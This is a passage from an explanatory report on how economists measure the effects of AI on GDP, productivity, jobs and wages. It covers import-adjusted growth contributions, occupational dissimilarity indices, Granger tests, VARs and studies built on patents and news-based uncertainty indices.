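By this calculation, imports cancel 63 cents of the dollar. Furman uses an import share of 75% for the build-out as a whole, which implies that equipment makes up about four-fifths of the spending he counts. Trade policy has helped keep the import share high. The Cato Institute points out that President Trump exempted most of this equipment from the new tariffs in mid-2025.

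Once the site opens, it also buys electricity. That electricity counts toward industrial production, but in GDP, electricity bought by a business is an intermediate input, meaning something used up in making another product. The same rule applies to much of what AI companies sell. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, but a law firm's is an intermediate input, so GDP rises only if the law firm's own output does. Carollo and colleagues found that AI developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is sales before subtracting purchased inputs, so it can grow quickly while GDP hardly changes.

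The build-out is much easier to see in the industrial figures of the countries that make the servers. Taiwan's industrial production was 29.8% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, and its output of computers, electronics and optical products was up 130.6%, according to *AI需求依舊火熱！10月工業生產年增29.8% 電腦電子產品業暴增130%* (黃, 2026). The economics ministry credited demand for AI and cloud services. Output of cars and car parts fell 3.9% over the same period, so this was not a general boom. Taiwan sells to the whole world, so its figures reflect global demand. One month's shipments can be unusually large, but output of computers and electronics was also up 85.1% over the first ten months of the year. By comparison, American industrial production rose 2.1% in the year to October.

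### High-technology output and electricity

The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* has a separate group for computers, communications equipment and semiconductors. The next table combines its shares and growth rates for the year to September 2025. Multiplying an industry's share by its growth rate gives its approximate contribution to growth in the whole index.

| Industry | Share of industrial production | Growth over the year | Contribution, percentage points |
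|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 0.19% | +17.4% | +0.03 |
| Communications equipment | 0.47% | −6.5% | −0.03 |
| Semiconductors and related components | 1.40% | +15.9% | +0.22 |
| All three | 2.07% | +10.8% | +0.22 |

Output in these industries grew fast, but they make up only about 2% of the index. Computer manufacturing, which includes servers, makes up less than 0.2%. Even if American computer output doubled in a year, the index would rise by less than 0.2%.

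Industrial production outside these three industries was flat, at 100.2 in 2022 and 100.0 in 2025 (2017 = 100), according to *Industrial Production* on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data library. Semiconductor output rose 26% over the same years, from 130.7 to 165.0. Any growth in total industrial production therefore came from high technology, but not necessarily from AI. The semiconductor figure also includes chips for cars and phones, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 gave federal subsidies to chip factories.

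The yearly changes are more useful than the three-year total. Semiconductor output grew 8.4% in 2022, 3.6% in 2023, 6.7% in 2024 and 14.2% in 2025. Only 2025 had faster growth than 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so if AI demand lifted American chip production, most of the effect came in 2025. The quarterly index for all three high-technology industries was 9.3% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It fell from the previous quarter, but the FRED series is not seasonally adjusted, so only the year-on-year comparison is reliable.

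Monthly changes can mislead even within manufacturing. Factory output rose in October 2026 because production of vehicles and parts jumped 4.4%. Without them it slipped 0.1%, according to webindia123's *US industrial production declines 0.4 pc in October* (2026). Business-equipment output rose 1%, but that category includes vehicles for businesses as well as computers, so the rise may not reflect the AI build-out.

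Electricity output is a more direct sign of AI activity, because data centres cannot import much of their electricity. The utilities index rose 4.4% in September and fell 4.3% in October, but data centres run day and night, so their demand does not swing like that. It should show up as a slow rise in electricity output after adjusting for temperature, most clearly in the regions where data centres cluster. The series for electricity alone is a better measure than the utilities index, which also includes natural gas.

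All of these industrial figures may soon change. In August the Federal Reserve (2026) announced an annual revision for the autumn that would add new benchmark data for manufacturing and move the base year to 2022. The October figures, published on 17 November, still used the 2017 base. Models already fitted to chip output will need to be refitted to the revised series.

### Three estimates of the contribution to GDP

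The simplest method subtracts growth in the categories that contain AI spending from GDP growth. Furman did this in September 2025 for information-processing equipment and software, and found that without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). The calculation is gross because it removes the investment but not the matching imports.

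Suppose GDP is 100 and grows by 2. Spending on AI equipment rises from 2 to 3, and foreign factories make 0.9 of the extra 1. By the gross method, AI equipment accounts for half of growth. After subtracting imports, it contributed 0.1, or one-twentieth of growth. The gross figure correctly measures what American companies bought, but readers often take it as a measure of how much weaker the economy would have been without AI.

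A second method subtracts imports. Soto and colleagues estimate each category's contribution to annualised growth in a quarter. Leaving out a small correction for compounding, their formula is

$$C_t \approx 400 \times \frac{N_{t-1}}{\mathrm{GDP}_{t-1}} \times \left(\frac{R_t}{R_{t-1}} - 1\right)$$

where $N$ is spending on the category at current prices and $R$ is the same spending after inflation. The factor of 400 turns a quarterly change into an annual percentage rate. If computers are 1% of GDP and real spending on them rises 10% in a quarter, they contribute 0.4 points.

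Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers, then include the contribution of net exports of computers and parts, which is usually negative. Consumers buy some imported computers, so the method counts only a fraction of the trade:

$$w_t = \frac{CG_t}{CG_t + CS_t}$$

Here $CG$ is trade in capital goods, such as machinery, and $CS$ is trade in consumer goods, both excluding cars. Imports and exports each have their own fraction. If imports of capital goods are $1,000 billion and those of consumer goods $700 billion, the method counts 59% of computer imports. That is probably too low for servers, which households do not buy, so the method may overstate AI's net contribution. It also includes all software and all power facilities, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Leaving out communications equipment has the opposite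 effect.

Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks* reported that AI-related spending contributed about 0.73 points of the economy's 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, and that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. The wording suggests that the 0.73 points are net of those imports. If so, the gross contribution was about 1.18 points, and subtracting imports reduced AI's share of growth from more than half to about a third.

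Furman's November 2026 estimate uses a third method, simulating the economy without the boom. He used FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. The program adds a correction to every equation so that the model reproduces what actually happened. It then changes one input, removing spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–2022 trend, and solves the model again. The difference between the two paths is the effect of the boom.

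That extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Three-quarters of it was imported, so the domestic part was about 0.33% of GDP. Furman found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Because the rise in GDP nearly equals the domestic spending, the indirect effects must roughly cancel in the model. Builders spend their wages, which raises output, but the model's central bank raises interest rates, which lowers it. The 0.3% built up over more than two years, so it added little more than 0.1 points a year to growth. That is far below the 0.73 points from Soto and colleagues' method, partly because Furman leaves out software and counts only spending above trend.

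Shareholders spend more when rising share prices make them feel richer, which economists call a wealth effect. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. With the wealth effect included, Furman's estimate is 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 points of unemployment. The extra 0.3% of GDP is less certain, because it depends on how much of the rise in share prices AI caused.

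The result also depends heavily on the import share. Furman thinks the true share may be higher, and at 85% the domestic part of the spending would fall from 0.33% to 0.20% of GDP. On the other hand, he warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calmer periods. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gain from using AI.

While the build-out grew, private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Construction spending on factories, adjusted for costs, fell 22% in a year. The build-out may have crowded out some of this investment by raising borrowing costs, but interest rates that were high for other reasons would have had the same effect.

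### Productivity and timing

If using AI makes people more productive, output per hour should rise faster. The build-out can also raise output per hour, even if no one works more efficiently, because workers have more equipment. Economists separate these effects with the equation

$$\Delta\log\frac{Y}{H} = \alpha\,\Delta\log\frac{K}{H} + \Delta\log A$$

where $Y$ is output, $H$ is hours worked, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $A$ is total factor productivity, the part of output that neither hours nor capital explains. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, capital per hour grows 2% and output per hour grows 2%, then extra capital explains 0.8 points and total factor productivity the other 1.2. Better use of AI should appear mainly in $A$.

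American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues concluded, in an analysis mostly from June 2026, that the rise began mostly before generative AI spread. They judged AI's overall effects on productivity and jobs to be small so far, though they saw some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later.

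The timing is strong evidence that AI did not cause the original rise. It is weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, because AI could have kept productivity growth high after the original cause faded. One check is whether the industries that use AI most have pulled further ahead. Soto and colleagues found that labour productivity grew faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries such as construction and hospitality. But the trend in each group had been fairly steady, so the exposed industries' lead mostly predates AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also found no break in total factor productivity growth.

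Timing also matters for the share of income that goes to capital. That share has long been rising, so the rise needs to speed up before it counts as evidence of AI's effect. In May 2026 the Stanford lab, which tracks twelve signs that AI is transforming the economy, rated the rising share as strong evidence, though its own chart shows a continuation of the long upward trend.

Several economists think AI has begun to show in the productivity figures. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first wrote that gains from experiments were not yet visible in national data, then changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision. Furman also thinks he sees a small gain, though he calls the signs debatable. Experiments consistently find that people do particular tasks faster with AI. In Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), American executives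 reported that AI had made their firms more productive. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the economy kept growing through 2025 although job creation was near zero, which implies that output per worker rose.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Barr added that the labour force had hardly grown either, so employers may have hired few people because few were available. If the missing workers would mostly have taken low-paid jobs, their absence raises average output per worker without anyone becoming more efficient. The argument also rests on a single revision, which the next one may reverse. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' measured gains, and that AI adoption was widespread but shallow.

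Time saved on a task also does not all become extra output. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for tasks that take up a tenth of all working hours by 20%, saving 2% of hours. If workers use half of the saved time productively, productivity rises by about 1%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over three years. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume workers use all the saved time productively. Measured productivity growth often moves by more than a percentage point from one quarter to the next, so an effect of 0.3 points could be undetectable.

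Judging by figures up to mid-2026, AI probably did not start the rise in productivity growth, but it may since have added a few tenths of a percentage point a year. Economists disagree about how large the effect will become. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that the tasks AI could then do would not produce very large gains, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects the potential gains to be massive. Models can now complete much longer tasks than in 2024, so an estimate like Acemoglu's should now include a larger share of work.

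### Whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast

Total employment is a poor test of whether AI replaces workers, because people who lose one job may find another. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at the mix of occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in occupations exposed to AI should fall, and the mix should change faster than it did after earlier new technologies.

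The lab measures the change with a dissimilarity index:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}\right|$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$ in month $t$, and month 0 is the starting point, which for generative AI is November 2022. Suppose an economy has 50% of its workers in offices, 30% in care and 20% in building, and the shares later become 47%, 32% and 21%. The changes are 3, 2 and 1 points, so the index is 3. This means that 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. Starting the same count when computers and the internet began to spread gives a benchmark for how fast the mix normally shifts when work changes.

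The lab's first report covered 33 months and found mostly stability, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The result had changed little by June 2026. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that the mix of jobs was still changing about as fast as it did in the computer and internet eras, and that people in highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer. According to the Stanford lab's summary of the 2026 work, exposure to AI had little relationship with changes in overall employment. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) reached the same conclusion after allowing for existing differences between exposed and other occupations.

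This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Computers and the internet changed a great deal of work, and a technology that changed jobs at the same pace would still matter. The index also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. Recessions, for example, change the mix of jobs by shrinking construction.

The index barely moves when losses are small relative to the whole workforce. If an occupation with 2% of all workers lost a quarter of them to other occupations, the index would rise by half a point. The data come from the Current Population Survey, a household survey, so they contain sampling error. This error makes the index positive even when no occupation's share of workers has changed, because the formula counts every chance rise or fall as a difference. Averaging several months of data reduces this problem.

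The index also cannot detect a change within an occupation. If software firms stop hiring graduates and hire the same number of experienced programmers instead, the share of programmers in the workforce stays the same. A Stanford study of payroll records found falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That age group held about 7% of the jobs in the study's sample, so such a fall could happen while the overall mix of occupations looked normal.

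### Why average pay can rise when nobody gets a raise

Suppose a firm has 20 juniors on $25 an hour and 80 seniors on $50, so average pay is $45 an hour. If four juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises 1.9% to $45.83, although nobody's pay has gone up and the firm's hourly wage bill has fallen from $4,500 to $4,400.

Changes in an average can be split into the part due to pay and the part due to the mix:

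$$\Delta \bar{w} = \sum_i s_{i,0}\,\Delta w_i + \sum_i w_{i,1}\,\Delta s_i$$

$s_i$ is each group's share of the workforce and $w_i$ is its hourly pay, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark before and after. In the example, the first sum is zero because no one's pay changed. The juniors' share fell from 20% to 16.7% and the seniors' share rose by the same 3.3 points, so the second sum is $0.033 \times (50 - 25)$, or about $0.83, which is the whole increase in average hourly pay.

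The change in mix can also hide a pay cut. If the firm reduced every senior's pay by 2%, to $49, the average would be $45 again. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that AI had no effect on pay, even though four people had lost their jobs and 80 had taken a pay cut.

The employment cost index mostly avoids this problem, unlike average hourly earnings. The Atlanta Fed's Wage Growth Tracker avoids it by comparing the pay of the same people twelve months apart and reporting the median change. Payroll companies also publish pay growth for workers who stayed in the same job. In the example, all these measures would show zero growth before the pay cut.

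Comparing average hourly earnings with the employment cost index gives a check on whether the mix of workers is changing. If employers across the country were shedding juniors, average hourly earnings should grow faster than the index. In the figures for mid-2026 they grew slightly more slowly, so there was no sign of a large shift away from juniors. The check is crude because the two figures end in different months and the index also covers benefits.

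Series that hold the mix fixed may miss some of AI's effect on pay, because part of that effect may come through changes in the mix. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI had employment rates 5 percentage points lower at first and earnings 13% lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. A graduate who starts work in a shop instead of a bank earns less, but neither job's rate of pay has changed, so the employment cost index misses the loss. The Wage Growth Tracker leaves out anyone who had no job a year earlier, including many new graduates. Measuring this loss requires data that follow graduates into their first jobs, whichever sector those jobs are in.

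## Testing whether AI activity moves before output and jobs

If AI affects output or jobs, unusually high AI activity should come before unusual growth or decline in them. Economists look for this pattern in the official figures with regressions that predict an outcome from earlier AI activity. Only about four years of data exist on generative AI, so the studies covering the longest periods use patents from earlier decades.

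### The predictive regression

A standard version is

$$100\,(\log Y_{t+h}-\log Y_{t-1}) = \alpha_h + \beta_h x_t + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_{h,j}\,g_{t-j} + \theta_h z_{t-1} + e_{t+h}$$

$Y$ is the outcome, such as employment, and the left-hand side is its approximate percentage growth from month $t-1$ to month $t+h$. $x_t$ is AI activity in month $t$, $g_{t-j}$ is the outcome's monthly growth $j$ months earlier, $z_{t-1}$ are controls such as interest rates, and $e_{t+h}$ is the part of the left-hand side that the equation doesn't predict. If the outcome is employment, $h$ is 12 and $\beta_h$ is −0.2, then employment a year later was 0.2% lower after a month with one extra unit of AI activity than after a month with the same past growth and controls.

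Growth is measured from $t-1$ because that is the last month before AI activity in month $t$ could have any effect. The equation includes past growth because strong hiring tends to continue and firms tend to buy new technology after good months. Without past growth, the estimated effect of AI would include growth from an expansion that was already under way.

The horizon $h$ should match the effect under study. A hiring freeze can appear within a quarter, while reorganising a firm around new software takes years. Long horizons leave fewer observations. With data up to October 2026 and a 24-month horizon, the last usable starting month is October 2024, before most firms had adopted AI. The observations also overlap, since two-year growth from January and two-year growth from February share 23 months. Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between nearby observations, correct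 for much of this overlap in long samples but less in short ones. Researchers should also fix the horizon before they see any results. Testing twelve unrelated horizons at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Results at different horizons are correlated, which lowers that figure, but it stays well above 5%.

The number of lags $p$ is how many past months the equation includes. Twelve is common with monthly data. Too few lags leave the errors correlated over time, and too many leave too few observations to estimate the coefficients well. In a system of six variables, twelve lags require 73 coefficients in each equation, including the constant, and 112 months of data leave only 100 observations to estimate them. Researchers often choose $p$ with an information criterion, a formula that rewards a better fit and penalises every added coefficient.

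The pandemic needs separate treatment because American payrolls fell by more than a tenth in April 2020. A regression minimises squared errors, so that month can outweigh years of ordinary ones. Ending the sample in 2019 avoids the problem but leaves out the years of generative AI. Researchers can instead estimate how many times more volatile March, April and May 2020 each were than a normal month, divide each month's data by its factor, and let the factor fade toward 1 afterwards. If the factor were 5 in May and 80% of the excess over 1 carried over each month, it would be 4.2 in June and about 3.6 in July.

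A study of AI's effect should use revised figures for output and jobs, because they are closer to what happened. A test of forecasting needs the first-published figures, which the St. Louis Fed archives release by release. It also needs an AI measure that was available when the forecast would have been made. Nobody could have used a count of May's patent filings to forecast June's employment, for example, because those filings were still secret.

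### Granger causality

The oldest version of the timing test comes from the economist Clive Granger. The researcher first predicts employment growth from its own past and records the sum of squared errors, $S_0$. The next step is to add past AI activity and record the new sum, $S_1$. The statistic

$$F=\frac{(S_0-S_1)/q}{S_1/(n-k)}$$

measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Here $q$ is the number of AI terms added, $n$ the number of observations and $k$ the number of coefficients in the larger equation. Suppose there are 100 months and four lags of each series, so $k$ is 9, and the sum of squared errors falls from 10 to 8.5. Then $F$ is about 4.0. If past AI activity had no predictive value, $F$ would exceed 2.5 only about 5% of the time, so economists would say that AI activity Granger-causes employment growth. The researcher then swaps the two series and tests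 whether employment growth helps to predict AI activity.

Despite its name, Granger causality does not show that one thing causes another. Sales of Christmas cards help to predict Christmas but don't cause it. Firms may likewise buy AI because they expect orders to grow. There is direct evidence of this for patents. Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, found that the Bank of England's forecasts of GDP growth a year ahead and of inflation two years ahead both helped to predict AI patent filings in the United Kingdom, even after allowing for past filings.

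A common cause can also act at different speeds. If higher interest rates cut technology spending within a quarter and employment a year later, falling AI investment will seem to predict job losses.

The test can also miss a real effect. If a firm stops recruiting graduates this year because it expects AI to do their work next year, employment falls before AI activity rises. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) describes a St. Louis Fed model in which optimism about AI raises output and inflation before productivity changes, because households and firms spend in advance. In such an economy, output would help predict the later gains from AI, and a researcher could easily mistake growth for their cause.

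### Tracing an effect over time

Granger's test gives only a yes-or-no answer, so economists estimate an impulse response to see how large an effect is and how long it lasts. An impulse response is the path of an outcome after an unexpected change, or shock, in another variable. For AI activity, the shock is the part of this month's value that earlier data did not predict.

Local projections are the simplest way to estimate the path. The researcher runs the predictive regression separately for each horizon $h = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ and plots the coefficients $\beta_h$ in order. Because the regression controls for the past, each coefficient measures what followed the part of AI activity that the past did not predict. The plotted lines are often jagged and their error bands wide, but a mistake at one horizon does not spread to the others.

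A vector autoregression, or VAR, estimates one month's dynamics and then works out the rest of the path. It has one equation per variable, and each equation predicts its variable from past values of them all. An invented example with AI activity $x$ and employment growth $g$ is

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad g_t = -0.1\,x_{t-1} + 0.3\,g_{t-1} + v_t$$

The forecast errors $u$ and $v$ are the surprises in each variable. If they were unrelated, $u$ would be the AI shock. But suppose that $v$ averages −0.1 in months when $u$ is 1. AI may have reduced hiring within the month, or weak hiring may have led firms to announce AI projects. The researcher cannot tell which from the data and has to make an assumption, usually by putting the variables in order. Each variable is then assumed to affect only those after it in the order within the same month.

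| Month | Employment growth after an AI shock of 1, AI ordered first | The same, employment ordered first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.37 | −0.23 |

Both columns come from the same equations and fit the data equally well. The difference between losing 0.37% and 0.23% of jobs comes entirely from the assumed order. Any study that puts its AI measure first assumes that nothing else in the economy can affect that measure until the following month.

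A researcher can avoid this assumption by using an instrument, an outside series that moves with the AI shock and is assumed to be unrelated to any other shock. The researcher regresses each forecast error on the instrument and compares the coefficients. If one more unit of the instrument goes with 2 more units of $u$ and 0.1 less of $v$, an AI shock that raises $u$ by 1 lowers employment growth by 0.05 points in the same month. Data can confirm that the instrument moves with AI activity, but can't prove that it is unrelated to the other shocks.

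### What AI patents predicted before generative AI

Gazzani and Natoli (2024), in *The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation*, applied local projections to US patent data. They used a patent office dataset that scores every patent from 0 to 1 for its AI content in each of eight fields, such as machine learning, computer vision and AI hardware. They averaged the scores of all patents filed in each month from January 1980 to December 2019. By 2019 the average was about 0.05, and about 16% of patents scored above 0.5.

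Their regressions include twelve lags of industrial production, consumer prices, employment, hours, hourly earnings, share prices, and one-year and ten-year Treasury yields, and follow each outcome for five years. They assume that the rest of the economy does not affect the AI content of patents within the same month.

Industrial production, employment and wages rose about two years after a shock, and consumer prices fell slightly. Total factor productivity peaked after five years. Gazzani and Natoli's charts show industrial production rising by less than 1% and employment by less than 0.5%, with 68% and 90% bands. A 68% band misses the true value about one time in three, compared with one in twenty for the more usual 95% band.

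The gains were uneven, with the wealthiest tenth of Americans increasing their share of wealth while the share of the bottom half fell. Employment rose about as much in industries with high AI exposure as in others, but wages seemed to grow more in the less exposed ones. Job openings rose more than separations, while layoffs increased and fewer people quit. The results on industries and job flows use data only from 2006 to 2019. After allowing for twelve months of lags and a five-year horizon, the usable shocks run from January 2007 to December 2014. That period covers one deep recession and its recovery, which is too little to separate the effect of patents on layoffs from that of the cycle.

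In slides for an IMF forum in November 2024, Gazzani and Natoli attribute about 20% of the variation in industrial production at the five-year horizon to AI shocks. This is surprisingly large, since a typical shock raises the average AI score by about a thousandth or less. The index may partly measure something broader, such as the spread of computing. Gazzani and Natoli tried to rule this out by controlling for the total number of patents, patents on robots, and measures of financial stress, and by removing the trend from the index. The main results hardly changed.

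They also tested whether the economy predicted AI patenting. Professional forecasts and a summary of many economic series did not. Past productivity and total patenting did, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.02, but adding them to past AI patenting improved the prediction very little. This makes reverse causation less of a concern in the American data, but the British result shows that we cannot assume it is absent elsewhere.

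#### The British evidence

Evgenidis and Fasianos built a quarterly count of AI patents from about 543,000 patents filed in the United Kingdom between 1982 and 2022. They labelled 1,165 patents by hand to train and test a simple classifier that sorts documents by the words in them. They then regressed the growth of AI filings on its own past and the Bank of England's forecasts, and used the part that neither explained as their instrument. This removes the reverse causation captured by the Bank's forecasts, but not reverse causation that comes from what firms know and the Bank does not.

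They used the instrument in a VAR with nine variables and four quarterly lags. Output and consumption rose by 0.3 percentage points at their peak, after about six quarters, and investment rose by 0.6. Unemployment fell, and real wages and hours rose. All bands are 68%.

The classifier is a weakness because it wrongly labelled 23% of ordinary patents as AI in its test. About half the test patents were AI, but AI patents are a minority of the full collection, so the same error rates there would mean that more than half of the roughly 190,000 "AI patents" were ordinary ones. The real error rate may be lower, because the paper puts AI patents at only slightly over 10% of filings in 2003, which would be impossible if the classifier mislabelled 23% of the rest. But the series probably still contains many general computing patents.

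AI patents came before expansions in both the British and American studies. Productivity rose within three months in the British data, by up to 0.15%, but only after several years in the American data. Evgenidis and Fasianos attribute the fast response to how easy software is to install. That does not explain the difference, because the American index covers the same kinds of patent.

Both studies also treat the filing date as the moment the public learns of an invention, but patent offices normally publish applications eighteen months after filing, and until late 2000 the US office kept them secret until it granted the patent. Companies know about their own inventions and may use them at once. But a rise in national productivity within three months of filing looks more like firms filing patents when business is already improving.

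#### How far the result carries over to generative AI

The patents mostly describe technologies other than today's language models. In the full American dataset, about half of the average AI score comes from knowledge processing and from planning and control, two fields that include much older software for storing facts and running automated systems. About 5% comes from natural language processing, the field that includes today's chatbots. The five-year results depend on shocks up to December 2014, before researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017. About half of the British patents that the classifier labelled as AI concern computer vision.

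The economic setting was different too. Earlier AI spread gradually inside products such as cameras and factory equipment. Generative AI reached office workers directly and came with a huge build-out that raises demand and interest rates before any gain in productivity. The patent studies are reasonable evidence that past AI inventions coincided with growth rather than mass unemployment, but they offer little guidance on the size or timing of generative AI's effect. The two-year lag, in particular, is measured from a patent filing rather than a product release.

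### What newspaper uncertainty about AI predicted

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Juan Reyes, an economist at King's College London, studies whether worry about AI affects the economy before AI itself does. Reyes starts with about 34,000 articles from American and European newspapers and news agencies that a news database had filed under AI, and counts those that contain a term for AI, a term for the economy and a term for uncertainty, such as "risk" or "unpredictable". The index is the share of each outlet's articles that meet this test, scaled so that the average for 2016 to 2022 is 100. It rose around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI that October and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The index measures press coverage, not AI activity.

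Reyes used monthly US data from January 2016 to April 2025 and put the index first in a VAR with share prices, hourly earnings, weekly hours, employment and industrial production. The volatility method described above gives the pandemic months less weight. Reyes relied on the order of the variables and also tried instruments.

The first instrument marks the 5% of months with the highest index values. Share prices rose 0.6% after such a shock, which is odd for a measure of worry, probably because months full of worry about AI are also full of excitement about it. Reyes therefore built a second index from all articles on AI and the economy, whether or not they mentioned uncertainty, and regressed the first index on it. The residual is high when there is more worry than the volume of coverage would predict. With this measure, share prices fell 1.1% after a shock.

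Six months later, in *Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) kept that residual only in months with a dated AI event, such as a model release or a new regulation. The fall in share prices shrank to 0.3%.

| | Highest 5% of months | Anxious coverage | Anxious coverage in event months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, first month | +0.6% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| Hourly earnings | Close to zero | −0.1%, deepening to nearly −0.2% | −0.1%, lasting |
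| Weekly hours, first month | Less than 0.1% lower | Nearly −0.2% | Nearly −0.2% |
| Employment | Brief small rise | −0.1%, indistinguishable from zero | Close to zero |
| Industrial production, first month | Slight rise | −0.2% | Slight fall |
| Share of variation in earnings explained at two years | 2.5% | 27.8% | 21.8% |

Each figure is the response to a shock of one standard deviation, and the bands are again 68%. The fall in hours lasted about ten months. Reyes suggests that employers keep staff they have paid to train but cut their hours, and that workers unsure what their skills will be worth bargain less hard. Uncertainty about government policy or financial markets, by contrast, reduced employment and output as well.

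The estimated first-month effects are small. A 0.2% cut to a 34-hour week is about four minutes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes weekly hours to the nearest tenth of an hour, or six minutes, so this effect is smaller than the smallest monthly change the published series can show. Averaging over many months can still detect it, but rounding adds noise to a small sample.

The instrument is also weak. The two newspaper indices move together so closely that the residual contains only 1% of the variation in the uncertainty index, and the instrument's F-statistic of 10.3 just passes the conventional threshold of 10. In the February paper, the residual is significantly linked, at the 5% level, to the forecast errors for hours, but not to those for share prices, earnings, employment or industrial production. The first-month effects consist of these links, so by the usual standard only the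 fall in hours is distinguishable from zero. Reyes instead takes the lack of significant links to the other four variables as a sign that the instrument is clean.

Most of the movement in the residual comes after ChatGPT's release, so the results depend on about 30 months. Inflation fell and pay growth slowed during those months, and Reyes leaves both inflation and interest rates out of the VAR. The lasting fall in earnings could partly reflect the end of an inflationary episode that coincided with heavy AI coverage. Adding interest rates might not settle this. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a study of unemployment risk, notes that the federal funds rate was above 3% in only two months of its data before the release, which makes the effects of high interest rates and AI hard to separate.

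Reyes finds that after six months, wages had done better in industries with more AI exposure. The correlation was 0.79, but it is based on eight industries, is absent in the first month and is weak after a year. Employment fell most, by about 2%, in leisure and hospitality, where few tasks are exposed to AI and the pandemic did exceptional damage. This estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that the shocks contain something besides AI.

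The evidence that worry about AI briefly reduced working hours is suggestive, and the evidence that this worry lowered pay is weaker. Neither is evidence about the effect of using AI.

### What sixteen quarters can detect

A researcher who wants to test generative AI directly has sixteen quarters, from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2026. Suppose employment growth that the controls do not explain has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points a quarter, and the AI measure is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the AI coefficient is then

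$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_x\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.3}{1\times\sqrt{16}} = 0.075$$

For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the effect has to be about three standard errors, or 0.23 points a quarter. On American payrolls of roughly 160 million, AI would have to destroy about 370,000 jobs a quarter to have an effect that large. Employers added only about 213,000 jobs a quarter in 2026.

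An effect of 0.05 points a quarter, or about 80,000 jobs, would take some 280 quarters (70 years) to detect. If the true effect were that size, a study of sixteen quarters could report a significant result only if its estimate were at least 0.16 points, more than three times too large. Significant results from short samples therefore tend to overstate the effect, and insignificant ones provide very little information.

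Monthly data give 48 observations instead of 16, but less than three times the information. AI adoption changes slowly, so it is nearly the same in all three months of a quarter, and monthly employment growth is noisier than quarterly growth. Longer horizons make the shortage of data worse, because 16 quarters contain only four separate one-year periods. Most researchers therefore compare states, industries or occupations to get more observations from the same period.

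### What trends do to the test

The calculation above is optimistic because it assumes that AI activity is uncorrelated with the controls. If the controls explain a share $R_x^2$ of the AI measure, the standard error is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1-R_x^2}$. Adoption has risen so steadily that a linear trend might explain 95% of it. In that case, controlling for the trend would raise the standard error from 0.075 to about 0.34, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 1 point a quarter.

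Leaving the trend out is worse, because regressing the level of one rising series on the level of another usually gives a significant result on the standard test even when the two are unrelated.

Abo-Zaid's study of inflation shows how much the choice of AI measure can matter when the data have trends. It relates quarterly US inflation from 2007 to 2025 to several measures of AI, controlling for the persistence of inflation and other influences. A broad index of AI activity is associated with about 0.2 percentage points of extra annual inflation on average. The figure is nearly 1 point for AI capital services, a measure of accumulated equipment and software, and indistinguishable from zero for patents. A shared trend would produce the largest estimate for the slow-moving capital measure, but so could the AI build-out's real demand for scarce chips and power.

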